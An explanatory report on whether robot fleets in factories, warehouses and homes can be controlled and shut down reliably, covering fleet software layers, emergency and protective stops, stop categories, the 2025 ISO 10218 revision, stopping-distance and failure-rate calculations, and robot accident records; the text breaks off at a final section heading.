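# Can robot fleets be controlled and shut down reliably in factories, warehouses and homes?

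## What does it take to control a robot fleet?

A robot fleet is a group of robots that share software and are managed together by one operator or maker. Fleets carry shelves through warehouses and load machines in factories. The robots that clean floors in millions of homes form fleets in a looser sense, where each robot works alone but one company supplies the software for the whole fleet. Controlling a fleet means being able to halt one robot or all of them, direct them remotely and replace their software, even when the network is down or the software itself is at fault.

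Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), the latest count from the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and IFR expects them to install another 655,000 in 2026. IFR uses the standards body ISO's definition of an industrial robot, roughly a reprogrammable arm with three or more axes, so the count excludes wheeled carriers and robot vacuum cleaners.

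IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) lists 2025 sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots, about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) and almost 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly household machines. These figures count robots sold during the year, not robots in use. Consumer sales in that one year were nearly seven times the number of industrial robots in use worldwide. The figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher.

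Amazon is the largest single operator. In June 2025 it announced its one millionth robot and a network of more than 300 facilities, or about 3,000 robots per building. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) still gives "more than a million" in October 2026, and reports that the company expects its number of robot arms to more than double this year. However, Amazon Robotics' own technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), mentions only "hundreds of thousands" of robots in its warehouses. The two figures may count different things. For example, the million may include every robot ever delivered, while the lower figure may cover only mobile robots now in use.

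Other companies publish less. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the Stretch fleet, which empties trailers and shipping containers, handles about 800,000 cases a week, but it doesn't give the number of robots. Outsiders therefore can't work out from these figures how many machines would stop if the fleet failed.

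### From an order to a turning wheel

Suppose a customer orders a kettle that is stored on a warehouse shelf. A cloud service, which is software running in a distant data centre, registers the order and creates a task to bring that shelf to a specific workstation. The task goes to the fleet manager, the software that gives the robots their tasks and routes and collects their status reports.

*DeepFleet* describes the warehouse as a graph, a set of points with permitted moves between them. It describes each robot by its position, its heading, its goal and whether it carries a load. A central coordinator issues the tasks, and each robot can drive forward by some number of points, turn by 90 or 180 degrees, load or unload, or wait. None of this is hard for one robot, but hundreds on a floor get in each other's way and cause traffic jams and deadlocks, in which each robot waits for another to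 move.

The fleet manager sends the chosen robot its order, normally by radio. Robots from different makers in the same building need a common message format, such as VDA 5050. *VDA 5050 in Logistics Operations*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), explains that the format standardises the orders sent to the robots and the feedback they return. The German automotive association VDA (2026) released version 3.0 in April 2026, the first version to take account of robots that navigate freely. The specification separates the functions of the fleet control from those of the robots, and deals separately with orders, actions, maps, zones, connection and state.

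A planner on the robot turns the order into an exact path. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR), a wheeled robot that finds its own way, can also plan around a box that has fallen into the aisle. Motion control then converts the path into a speed for each wheel and corrects that speed many times a second. Electronics between the battery and the motors, called motor drives, convert the speed into electric current for the motors, which turn the wheels and move the shelf.

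Each layer reacts faster than the one above it and has less information. A motor drive can respond within about a thousandth of a second but has no data on customer orders. The cloud service has all the orders, but a message from it might take half a second to arrive over a poor connection. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 cm in that time, so it could hit someone nearby before the message arrives.

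For this reason engineers place a safety controller beside the chain, close to the motors. It is a separate, specially certified computer or circuit that can stop the motors whatever the main software does. It has its own inputs, typically a laser scanner covering the floor ahead and the stop buttons on the housing, and its own connection to the drives and brakes. If a person comes too close, the controller triggers a protective stop. Pressing a stop button triggers an emergency stop, which needs a deliberate reset. Neither stop should depend on the planner, the fleet manager or the cloud.

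Safety and non-safety functions are less separate in practice than on a diagram. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a German testing company, notes that a driverless vehicle's control system has to handle both together, and that some functions affect both. For example, the planner sets speed to keep the robot on schedule, but speed and load also determine how far the robot travels after the brakes engage, so the safety system has to limit speed too.

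Controlling a fleet also depends on the building, since a braking distance that the maker measured on dry concrete is of limited use on an oily floor. ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers autonomous mobile robots (ISO, 2023). According to the trade magazine Process Online, the standard also puts requirements on the user, because it defines the system as the vehicles plus the facility around them.

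This layout partly limits the damage that bad software can do. If a fault in the fleet manager sends five hundred robots to the wrong aisle, each robot should still brake for a person in its path. But the safety controllers will not keep the robots out of that aisle, because they have no information about where the robots should be.

### Four powers

"Control" covers at least four powers, and people who claim to have control of a fleet often have only some of them.

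Controlling a fleet requires knowing where the robots are, what they are doing and whether they are working properly. The fleet manager gets most of this from status reports, so a robot that loses its connection disappears from the screen even though it may still be moving. AI models can also forecast the robots' movements. *DeepFleet* tested four such models on seven warehouse floors that were not used in training, with each model predicting the next 60 seconds. The best one estimated the share of time that robots lose to congestion with an error of 3.4%, but its predicted paths were on average 8.7 metres away from the real ones. It was therefore good at predicting congestion but much worse at predicting where a given robot would be. Amazon says that DeepFleet will coordinate the fleet and improve its travel time by 10%, but the paper evaluates only the forecasts.

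Stopping is the only part of fleet control that engineers can build entirely into the robot. If the radio link fails, the safety controller can still use the robot's scanner and stop button to halt it. That is enough for one robot with someone standing next to it, but stopping a thousand robots from one place requires a network that can carry the signal to all of them.

Correcting a robot means getting it out of a bad situation by cancelling its task, sending it another way or helping it past an obstacle. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a query from the robot or approves a step, but the robot still controls its own movements. In teleoperation, the person steers those movements directly. IFR notes that most current humanoid applications are specialised and often still need teleoperation, so correction is a routine part of running them. If an operator can stop robots but not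 correct them, the stopped robots block the floor and people have to walk in to deal with them.

Changing the software is the slowest of the four powers but has the broadest effect. A stop lasts until somebody resets it, while a new software version changes how every robot behaves from then on, including how it responds to the other three powers. An update is the only lasting way to fix a fault that all the robots share, but it can easily introduce a new fault into all of them.

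Different people usually hold these powers. A shift supervisor can press a button but cannot edit the planner, and the maker's engineers, who can edit it, may be on another continent when someone needs to press the button. Renting divides the powers among more companies. IFR reports that "robots as a service", where the customer pays for use instead of buying the machine, is already the dominant model for transport and logistics robots in the United States. Agility Robotics supplies humanoids to warehouses on the same basis. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Corpuz and Bogle, 2026) explains that Agility's software for designing and running the robots' workflows runs in AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A warehouse that rents these robots therefore relies on both Agility and Amazon for part of its control over them.

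### Reliable in two directions

A reliable robot fleet has to stop when someone needs it to and keep running when nothing is wrong. Safety engineers worry about missed stops and operations managers complain about needless ones, but measures that reduce one problem often make the other worse.

Take a robot with two scanners, and suppose that each misses one person in 1,000 and causes one false stop every 100 hours. If either scanner alone can stop the robot, and if their faults are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million times. But the false stops now add up to one every 50 hours. If the designer instead requires both scanners to agree, false stops almost disappear and the robot misses about one person in 500, twice as many as with a single scanner. (Real faults are often not independent, which makes the one in a million too optimistic.)

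Needless stops become a bigger problem as a fleet grows. If each robot stops for no reason once in 200 working hours, a fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day will have 100 such stops daily, and somebody may have to walk to each one. Every halted robot also gets in the way of others. *DeepFleet* measures this interference as congestion delay, the share of travel time that robots lose to one another. It is the actual time minus the time the same trip would take if robots could pass through each other, divided by the actual time. A trip that takes 100 seconds but would take 80 without traffic has a congestion delay of 20%.

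False stops are a safety problem as well as a business cost. Staff who reset a robot thirty times a shift for no reason will probably stop checking the area before they press reset, and a manager under pressure will be tempted to shrink the area the scanner covers. When a fault halts many robots at once, the stopped robots can block routes that people need.

### "Off" is not always safe

A robot that has to stop should enter what engineers call its safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm when something is wrong. Safety standards sort stops into categories by whether and when the power goes off, and the right choice depends on the machine.

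Cutting the power is a nearly ideal way to stop a wheeled carrier on a flat floor. Designers commonly use brakes that need electricity to stay released, so they engage and hold the robot still when the power goes off. The stopped robot can still get in the way, which can be dangerous if it blocks a fire door.

An arm holding a load is harder to shut down safely. According to Infobae, Amazon's Robin arm lifts parcels with eight suction cups. Brakes in the joints can hold such an arm in position without power, but a suction cup grips only as long as the vacuum lasts. The safe state may therefore be to stand still with the gripper powered, at least until someone has cleared the space underneath. But if the arm has pinned a person against a table, holding it in place keeps them trapped, so rescuers need a way to release the joints.

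Unlike a parked carrier, most humanoids are dynamically stable, which means that they need power and active control to stay upright. If the power is cut, the robot falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Its safe state is more like sitting or kneeling, and getting there takes a few seconds of power, along with working sensors and balance software. If the balance software has failed, there may be no good option. Standards do not yet settle the matter. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

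### Factory, warehouse, home

The same robot is easier to control in some settings than in others. The table shows the typical case for each setting, but individual sites differ.

| | Factory | Warehouse | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is nearby | Staff, often on the far side of a fence | Staff, temporary workers, drivers; some zones closed to people | Residents, children, guests, pets |
| Who has training | Machine operators and technicians | Technicians in depth, other staff briefly | Usually nobody |
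| Who owns the network | The factory | The warehouse operator, often with a maker's cloud behind it | The household owns the router, the maker runs the cloud |
| Who can reach a button | Anyone at the machine | Anyone beside the robot or at the edge of its zone | Whoever is at home, if the robot has a button |

Robots are easiest to control in factories, where a fence keeps most people away from an arm and opening the gate can stop it. Warehouses used to fence off their robots too, but are moving away from this. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), many of Amazon's mobile robots still work in restricted areas, while the newer Proteus shares its space with people. Without a fence, the scanner and the safety controller have to protect people from the robot.

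Robots can do exactly what the fleet manager orders and still harm workers by setting a pace that wears them out, which a stop button does not prevent. IBTimes UK also describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, which drew partly on records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries than conventional ones but 77% more injuries that were less severe, and the researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase. The study cannot show that a particular robot caused an injury, and the data are old.

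Homes lack almost all the safeguards that factories and warehouses rely on. They have no fence, no technician on shift and nobody assigned to watch the robot, and the company that can change its software has no one there. For now, most home robots can do little harm, since a floor cleaner that malfunctions can do little worse than trip someone. The full-size humanoids in IFR's count are meant for commercial and professional work, where an employer can train the people around them, but a household that buys one will not have that training.

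## What happens when someone presses the stop button?

The stop button on a robot is a mechanical switch wired to the safety controller. Pressing it cuts the power to the motors, either at once or after a short braking phase. The robot then stays still until someone resets the button and separately restarts the machine.

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the current international standard for emergency stops, describes an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce harm to people, machinery or work in progress. The stop must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing. Designers must also ensure that nobody needs to weigh the consequences before pressing it.

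### From the button to standstill

Suppose a carrier is driving down a warehouse aisle at 2 metres per second, about the speed of a slow jog, and a worker hits the red button on its side.

The button usually contains two contacts that stay closed in normal operation, with a small current flowing through each. Pressing the button forces both contacts open and interrupts the currents, which stops the robot. A cut cable or a loose plug also interrupts the current and stops the robot. If pressing the button closed the contacts instead, nobody would notice a cut cable until they needed the button. Approved buttons also have "positive opening", in which the plunger pushes the contacts apart directly, because a spring might be too weak to separate contacts that have welded together.

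The safety controller reads the two contacts as separate channels. If both open, it stops the robot. If only one opens, there is a fault, and the controller should still stop the robot and block a reset until someone has repaired it. Engineers have to set this up themselves. The documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, tells them to add a separate function that compares the two contacts. It also says they are responsible for detecting short circuits between the two channels, which the platform's emergency-stop function does not check for.

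The controller then acts on the motor drives. It can cut the motors' torque immediately, which engineers call "safe torque off", or let the motors brake the wheels first and then cut the torque. Without torque, the motors no longer drive the wheels, but the wheels can keep turning. Schneider Electric, which makes such drives, warns users to keep everyone out of the danger zone while a machine coasts down. If friction slowed the carrier by only 0.2 metres per second each second, it would roll for 10 metres. Carriers therefore rely on brakes that engage without power.

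The stop remains in force after the carrier halts. The button latches when pressed, and under ISO 13850 no start command may work on anything it has stopped until someone releases it by hand. The instructions should tell that person to inspect the machine first. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow a separate command to do so. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* adds that engineers may have to program this extra step themselves, depending on their risk analysis.

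Requiring a separate restart after the stop button is reset is particularly important in a fleet, because the fleet manager may still have an unfinished order for the stopped robot. If the robot resumed that order as soon as someone twisted the button to reset it, it could run that person over.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

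- **Category 0:** the power to the motors goes off at once. The machine coasts to a halt or its mechanical brakes stop it.
- **Category 1:** the motors brake the machine under power, and the power goes off when it has stopped.
- **Category 2:** the motors brake the machine under power, and the power stays on afterwards.

The American standard NFPA 79 also defines stops by category, according to the trade magazine Control Design. For an emergency stop, ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1, and a risk assessment determines which to use. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode and says that it may not be used as a shutdown in the event of danger. The motors still have power after a category 2 stop, so a fault in the software or the drives could set the machine moving again.

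A Category 0 stop is the easiest to trust because it depends on the fewest parts, but it can be rough. An arm moving at full speed may swing off its planned path when each joint brakes on its own, and a sudden halt may throw a load off a carrier. A Category 1 stop is gentler, and it may also be shorter on a machine with weak mechanical brakes.

The drawback of a category 1 stop is the delay before the power goes off. On the IRC5, a controller for ABB's robot arms, a category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the arm and cuts the power after about one second, according to ManualsLib's *Product manual*. The power cut may be the only guaranteed part of such a stop. Schneider Electric describes the braking phase on its equipment as not safety-relevant. If a carrier with a one-second delay failed to brake at all, it would travel another 2 metres at full speed before the power went off and the mechanical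 brakes engaged. Designers can reduce this risk by shortening the delay or by having the safety controller monitor the braking.

Both permitted categories end with the power off, which suits a carrier but not a robot that needs power to stay upright.

### Protective stops, pauses and lockout

A robot can also stop in several ways that don't involve the red button, and confusing them is dangerous.

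| | What sets it off | Power afterwards | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person | Off | Manual reset, then a separate start |
| Protective stop | A scanner, light curtain or gate switch | Off or on | Reset by hand, or automatically if the risk assessment allows it |
| Ordinary pause | An operator or the fleet manager | Usually on | A software command, at any time |
| Lockout | A technician, before maintenance | Isolated and locked off | The technician removes the lock |

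A protective stop is part of normal work. People may cross a carrier's path a hundred times in a shift, and resetting and restarting the robot each time would make the work take far longer, so a protective stop may leave the power on. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes a robot arm whose emergency stop always ends with the torque off. The arm's protective stop can either end the same way or hold it in position under power.

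An ordinary pause offers much less protection than an emergency stop. The fleet manager sends a message, the robot's main software carries out the instruction, and another message can end the pause a second later. Reaching into a paused robot's gripper is therefore unsafe, even though the robot looks exactly like one in an emergency stop.

Lockout is the only one of the four that makes a machine safe to work on. A technician switches off the supply, puts a personal padlock on the switch, keeps the key, and then checks that the machine is dead. On a battery-powered carrier, this means disconnecting the battery. An emergency stop is no substitute, because a colleague who doesn't know about the repair can release the button. ISO does not count an emergency stop as a measure against unexpected start-up. A separate standard, ISO 14118, covers unexpected start-up, and CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the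 European edition of the safety standard for industrial robots, lists it among the documents that robot makers have to apply.

### Why the stop bypasses the main software

The simplest reason for the stop signal to bypass the main software is that this software may be what has failed. If the signal had to pass through the planner and the planner froze, pressing the button would do nothing, and the motors would keep carrying out their last command.

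Another reason is that a safety controller is easier to test. It has a handful of inputs and a few simple rules, so engineers can go through the ways it might fail and check what happens in each case. They can't do this for a planner that combines maps, camera images and traffic forecasts. Hoffmann (2024), in *Humanoid robots*, a lecture course at the Czech Technical University in Prague, warns that AI systems that work 99.9% of the time are not good enough to do a safety controller's job. If 100 people a day walked in front of a robot with such a system, it would miss one person every ten days on average.

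Keeping the stop on a separate chain from the planner also makes updates easier. A maker that changes the planner every month only has to show that the new version cannot interfere with the stop, instead of proving each time that the stop still works.

A category 1 stop may use the ordinary motor control for braking. Someone also has to enter the safety controller's settings, such as the size of the area that the scanner monitors, and a wrong setting can make the stop fail even when every component works.

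### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both its parts, replacing the 2011 editions. Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for the companies that build robots into a working installation. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), the revision focused on making explicit the safety function requirements that the old text only implied.

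The biggest practical change is to performance levels, which grade safety functions from a to e by how rarely they may fail dangerously. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the old editions required level d for all safety functions. The new ones give each function its own default level, and a designer who departs from it must carry out and document a fuller risk assessment. It is unclear how binding the list of defaults is. IBF Solutions describes the annex that contains it as informative, while the switch maker IDEC lists an annex on the performance of safety functions as normative, meaning part of the requirements.

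The default for an emergency stop is now level c, one grade below the level d for a protective stop, such as one triggered by a scanner. The likely reason is that ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a backup that designers may not use in place of guards or sensors. It is needed only in the rare case that everything else has failed, while a scanner has to work every time someone walks past. Makers can exceed the default, and Doosan Robotics rates its emergency stop at level e and its protective stop at d.

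The new editions also require a "normal stop", which must halt the robot safely without dropping the load, for example at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions says that one purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop, which suggests that people have been using it as an off switch. Robots too weak to do much harm get their own class with lighter requirements, usually level b. The new editions cover cybersecurity for the first time, where it affects safety.

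However, the standard leaves large gaps for robot fleets. The first part of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and the hazards of a robot driving around on a mobile platform. If a warehouse mounts an arm on a carrier, the standard covers the arm, but the warehouse has to use the standard for driverless trucks for the driving. *Robotics* also doesn't apply to robots built before its publication, which leaves out over four million industrial robots in factories, by IFR's count.

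### How far the robot still travels

No robot stops on the spot. It first covers some distance at full speed while the contacts, the controller and the brakes respond, and then some more while it slows down. If it slows at a steady rate, the total is

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the rate of braking. The second term follows from the fact that braking takes v ÷ a seconds and that the average speed during that time is half of v.

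If the carrier in the aisle is moving at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² (losing 2 m/s of speed every second), it travels 0.2 metres before the brakes engage and 1.0 metre while braking, or 1.2 metres in all. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

| Case | Speed | Reaction time | Braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 m/s | 0.1 s | 2 m/s² | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m |
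| Half the speed | 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 2 m/s² | 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 m |
| Higher speed | 3 m/s | 0.1 s | 2 m/s² | 0.3 + 2.25 = 2.55 m |
| Load that doubles the total weight | 2 m/s | 0.1 s | 1 m/s² | 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2 m |
| Oily floor | 2 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.2 + 4.0 = 4.2 m |
| Slow reaction | 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 m |

Speed matters most because braking distance grows with its square, which is why slowing down near people works so well. The new ISO 10218 caps "reduced speed" for industrial robots at 250 millimetres per second. A carrier moving at that speed, with the same brakes as in the starting case, would stop within about 4 centimetres.

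The load row assumes that the brakes can deliver only a fixed force, so a carrier twice as heavy slows down half as quickly. On a slippery floor, better brakes don't help because the wheels' grip limits braking. Extra weight makes little difference there, because it also presses the wheels harder onto the floor. A tall or loose load may also topple if the carrier brakes as hard as it can.

Stopping time is harder to calculate for robot arms. Hoffmann points out that it depends on the arm's posture and planned motion as well as its speed, tool and load. Part 1 of ISO 10218 therefore contains a binding annex on how to measure stopping time and distance.

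A scanner has to detect people at more than the stopping distance, because people move too. In the starting case the carrier needs 1.1 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 metres in that time. The scanner would have to trigger the stop when the two are about 3 metres apart. Hoffmann describes a case study with a robot arm in which the required distance came to 1.17 metres. The calculation covered only the robot's base, so the arm's full reach of 0.8 metres had to be added, for a total of 1.97 metres.

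### What a button cannot do

A button helps only if someone can reach it. The button on a carrier's housing moves with the carrier, so a worker may have to run after the machine to stop it, and a person trapped on the far side may not be able to reach it. Buttons on walls and pillars stay put, but people need to know which machines each one stops, because a worker who stops one carrier may still be standing in the path of the next. ISO calls what a button stops its "span of control". By default the span is the whole machine, but it can also be a section of it or a group of machines, and it has to be clearly identifiable. The second part of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) addresses the span of control for installations with several robots.

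The stop also starts late, because somebody has to notice the danger and press the button. If that takes the worker in the aisle one second, the carrier travels 2 metres before the press and another 1.2 metres after it. If it takes two seconds, the total is 5.2 metres. A scanner starts the same stop without the human delay, which is why designers may not rely on the button alone.

Cutting the power can also make a suction or magnetic gripper drop its load. ISO therefore notes that some equipment, such as magnetic clamps and brakes, may have to keep running during an emergency stop. Halting one machine can endanger people at another, for instance if an oven keeps pushing out hot parts after the robot that removes them has stopped. This is one reason ISO lets designers limit a stop button's effect to part of a linked installation.

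A robot can still hold a lot of energy when its motors are off. The battery remains charged, compressed air stays in the hoses, and a raised load can fall if a brake slips or a hose bursts. An emergency stop does not remove these hazards, so before maintenance a technician has to lower the load, release the pressure and isolate the battery as part of the lockout.

Finally, stopping a robot that has clamped part of someone's body keeps the pressure from rising further but may leave the person pinned. IBF Solutions explains that the new ISO 10218 distinguishes this kind of contact from contact in which the robot pushes a person who can move away. ISO requires that an emergency stop must not hinder the release of trapped people, and allows it to trigger other actions, such as reversing the movement. Part 1 of ISO 10218 also has a section on moving a robot without drive power, which staff need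 to know how to do before an accident. On some arms, releasing a brake lets the joint sag under its own weight, so rescuers have to support the arm first.

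## How likely is a stop to fail when it is needed?

A stop on a well-designed robot rarely fails. At a failure rate that robot standards allow, and with a test every month, about one press in 8,000 would have no effect. A single robot might never have such a failure in its working life, but a fleet of 100,000 robots would have about twelve a year. Accident records suggest that people get hurt more often because nobody switched the robot off before they went near it than because a stop failed.

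### How the standard grades a stop

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines performance levels a to e. The levels are based on what the current edition calls the "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour", according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to do its job, as when a welded contact keeps the motors powered after someone has pressed the stop button. A fault that halts the robot for no reason doesn't count as a dangerous failure.

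Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the band for each level. The table gives the bands for levels c, d and e and converts them into failures for a fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours between failures on one robot | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million | 6 to 18 |
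| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million | 0.6 to 6 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million | 0.06 to 0.6 |

Designers calculate such rates because they cannot measure them on a single robot, where the average wait for one failure would be centuries. Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists four inputs: the structure of the circuit, the average time until each channel fails dangerously, the share of faults that self-checks find, and the protection against faults that affect both channels.

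Besides level d, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required a "Category 3" structure, in which no single fault may disable the function. This usually meant two channels. The 2025 edition, with its defaults of level c for emergency stops and level d for protective stops, no longer requires the second channel. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, written by a committee member from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that a design without a second channel can now qualify if its rate of dangerous failures is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The committee took years to agree on that number, which is slightly better than the middle of level d. The author welcomes the change because modern electronics can be more reliable than older mechanical parts, though his employer sells such electronics.

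### What the rate means for a fleet

Suppose that the emergency stop on each of the 1,000 robots fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, close to the new limit. The fleet runs 6 million hours a year in total, so the expected number of failures is

1,000 × 6,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 3 per year

These are three robots with a stop that no longer works, which harms nobody until someone needs it. How long that lasts depends on testing. If staff test every stop after each 500 operating hours, about once a month, a fault may appear just after a test or just before the next one, and on average it stays hidden for 250 hours. The share of time for which a given stop doesn't work is therefore

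5 × 10⁻⁷ × 250 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

If someone presses each robot's stop button in an emergency once a year, a fleet of 1,000 robots has an average of 0.125 failed presses a year, or one every eight years. A fleet of 100,000 has 12.5 a year.

Testing is the cheapest way to improve these figures, since it needs no new hardware.

| Test interval | Average time a fault stays hidden | Failed presses, 1,000 robots | Failed presses, 100,000 robots |
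|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours (daily) | 10 hours | 1 in 200 years | 1 in 2 years |
| 500 hours (monthly) | 250 hours | 1 in 8 years | about 12 a year |
| 6,000 hours (yearly) | 3,000 hours | 1 or 2 a year | about 150 a year |

The calculation treats the failure rate as constant, as does an ISO technical report on calculating such rates, although buttons and brakes wear out with age. It also assumes that every test finds every fault and that staff repair each fault immediately. A test that only checks whether a warning light comes on would miss a brake that no longer holds. The calculation also assumes that emergencies are no more likely when the stop is broken. That may be too optimistic, because water in the electronics could make a robot misbehave and disable its stop at the same time.

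Protective stops need a different calculation because they are used constantly. If people cross a robot's path a hundred times a shift, someone will walk in front of a robot with a failed scanner long before the monthly test finds the fault, so more frequent manual tests would hardly help. At the same failure rate, the fleet would have about three cases a year in which someone steps in front of a robot whose protective stop doesn't work, though the main software may still brake in time or the person may step aside.

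ISO 13849-1 was written mainly for such frequent use. DGUV points out that the standard applies only to functions needed more than once a year, and refers designers to IEC 61508 for anything rarer. An emergency stop that someone presses once a year is at that limit.

### Self-checks and second channels

Electronic self-checks can run far more often than a person can press a button. For instance, the safety controller may send a short pulse through each circuit to see whether it comes back, or check that the drive has cut the torque. If it finds a fault, it halts the robot, which turns a dangerous failure into a needless stop. The share of dangerous failures that the checks find is called "diagnostic coverage". Keyence classes coverage as medium from 90% and high from 99%.

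For a single channel that relies on periodic checks, ISO 13849-1 requires at least 100 checks for every time the function is needed. A scanner that stops the robot 100 times in an eight-hour shift would need a check about every three seconds. DGUV notes that a check at the moment of use is also acceptable if it prevents the hazard.

According to ELE Times, a single channel can meet the limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ if it fails dangerously once in 62 years on average and its checks find 90% of those failures. Multiplying these figures gives less than half that rate, but the standard's method also accounts for the chance that the checking circuit breaks first.

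A second channel helps because both channels have to fail before the stop does. How much it helps depends on the beta factor, the share of failures that hit both channels at once. A flood, a power surge or a forklift that crushes both cables can cause such a failure.

For example, a channel might fail dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, have no self-checks and be tested every 500 hours. Used alone, it would be broken 0.125% of the time, so one press in 800 would fail. With two such channels and no shared failures, both would have to break between the same two tests for a stop to fail. The chance that both are broken t hours after a test is about (5 × 10⁻⁶ × t)², which averages roughly 0.0002% over the 500 hours.

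| Design | Beta factor | Presses that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | 1 in 800 |
| Two channels | 0% | 1 in 480,000 |
| Two channels | 2% | 1 in 37,000 |
| Two channels | 10% | 1 in 7,900 |
| Two channels | 100% | 1 in 800 |

Even at a beta factor of 2%, shared failures account for more than nine in ten failed presses. Adding a third channel would achieve little, since a flood would probably reach that one too. Making the channels less alike and keeping them apart would help more. Under ISO 13849-1, designers must score their precautions and reach at least 65 points. *ISO 13849-1:2023*, an engineer's online guide named after the standard, gives a worked example of an emergency stop that gets 15 points for separate cable routes and 20 for different kinds of input device.

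### Two copies of the same program

Two channels give no protection against a software fault if both run the same program. Suppose the program cuts the power only if the robot's speed is above zero, and the programmer forgot that the speed reading is negative when the robot reverses. If someone presses the stop button while the robot is reversing at half a metre per second, both computers read −0.5 and leave the power on. The comparison between the channels finds no fault because the two results match.

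For faults like this, the beta factor is 100%. The failure rate per hour means very little because the program doesn't wear out. The same error has been in every robot in the fleet since the first day, and every press of the stop button fails while the robot is reversing. A monthly test on robots driving forwards would never find the problem.

Two different programs written by separate teams offer more protection, although both teams may be working from the same mistaken specification. ISO 13849-1 relies mostly on rules for developing the software, with reviews and tests at each stage. DGUV explains that these rules can be one level less strict when the two channels are diverse. It also says that the standard contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. The ELE Times author objected to the old rule on second channels partly because he considers design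 faults a bigger concern than random hardware failures in complex technology.

### What people were doing when robots hurt them

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) covers 41 confirmed deaths, found by searching the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless". In 32 of them, the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance. In 12 of the 17 maintenance cases where the reports describe the type of work, it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

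Layne works for NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015. The counts may differ partly because they included different machines, since there is no agreed definition of a robot. Layne also believes that his keyword search missed some deaths.

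NIOSH and its state partners have investigated a few of the deaths in detail. A robot's arm struck a worker who had entered a die-casting cell without cutting the power. Another worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine began its next cycle. A laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a warehouse worker who was removing debris from it. In every investigated case that Layne describes, the robot had power and nobody had properly shut it down or locked it out. Even a perfectly reliable emergency stop would have helped only if someone had pressed it beforehand.

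The Korean record is larger and includes injuries. In *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) analysed 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance and 46% during normal operation, but those during operation typically involved unusual tasks, such as removing an object without stopping the robot properly. The researchers attribute 237 accidents to unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which someone entered a dangerous place. They classify only 26, or 7%, as "faulty correction and breakdown/failure", although another 35 labelled "maloperation" may include some malfunctions.

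The label "unsafe behaviour" can hide a missing safeguard. If a worker can walk up to a moving arm, either there is no guard or the guard lets people through. NIOSH made a similar point about the die-casting death in CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985), judging that the safeguard was probably less effective against deliberate than accidental entry.

### Absent, bypassed, out of reach or broken

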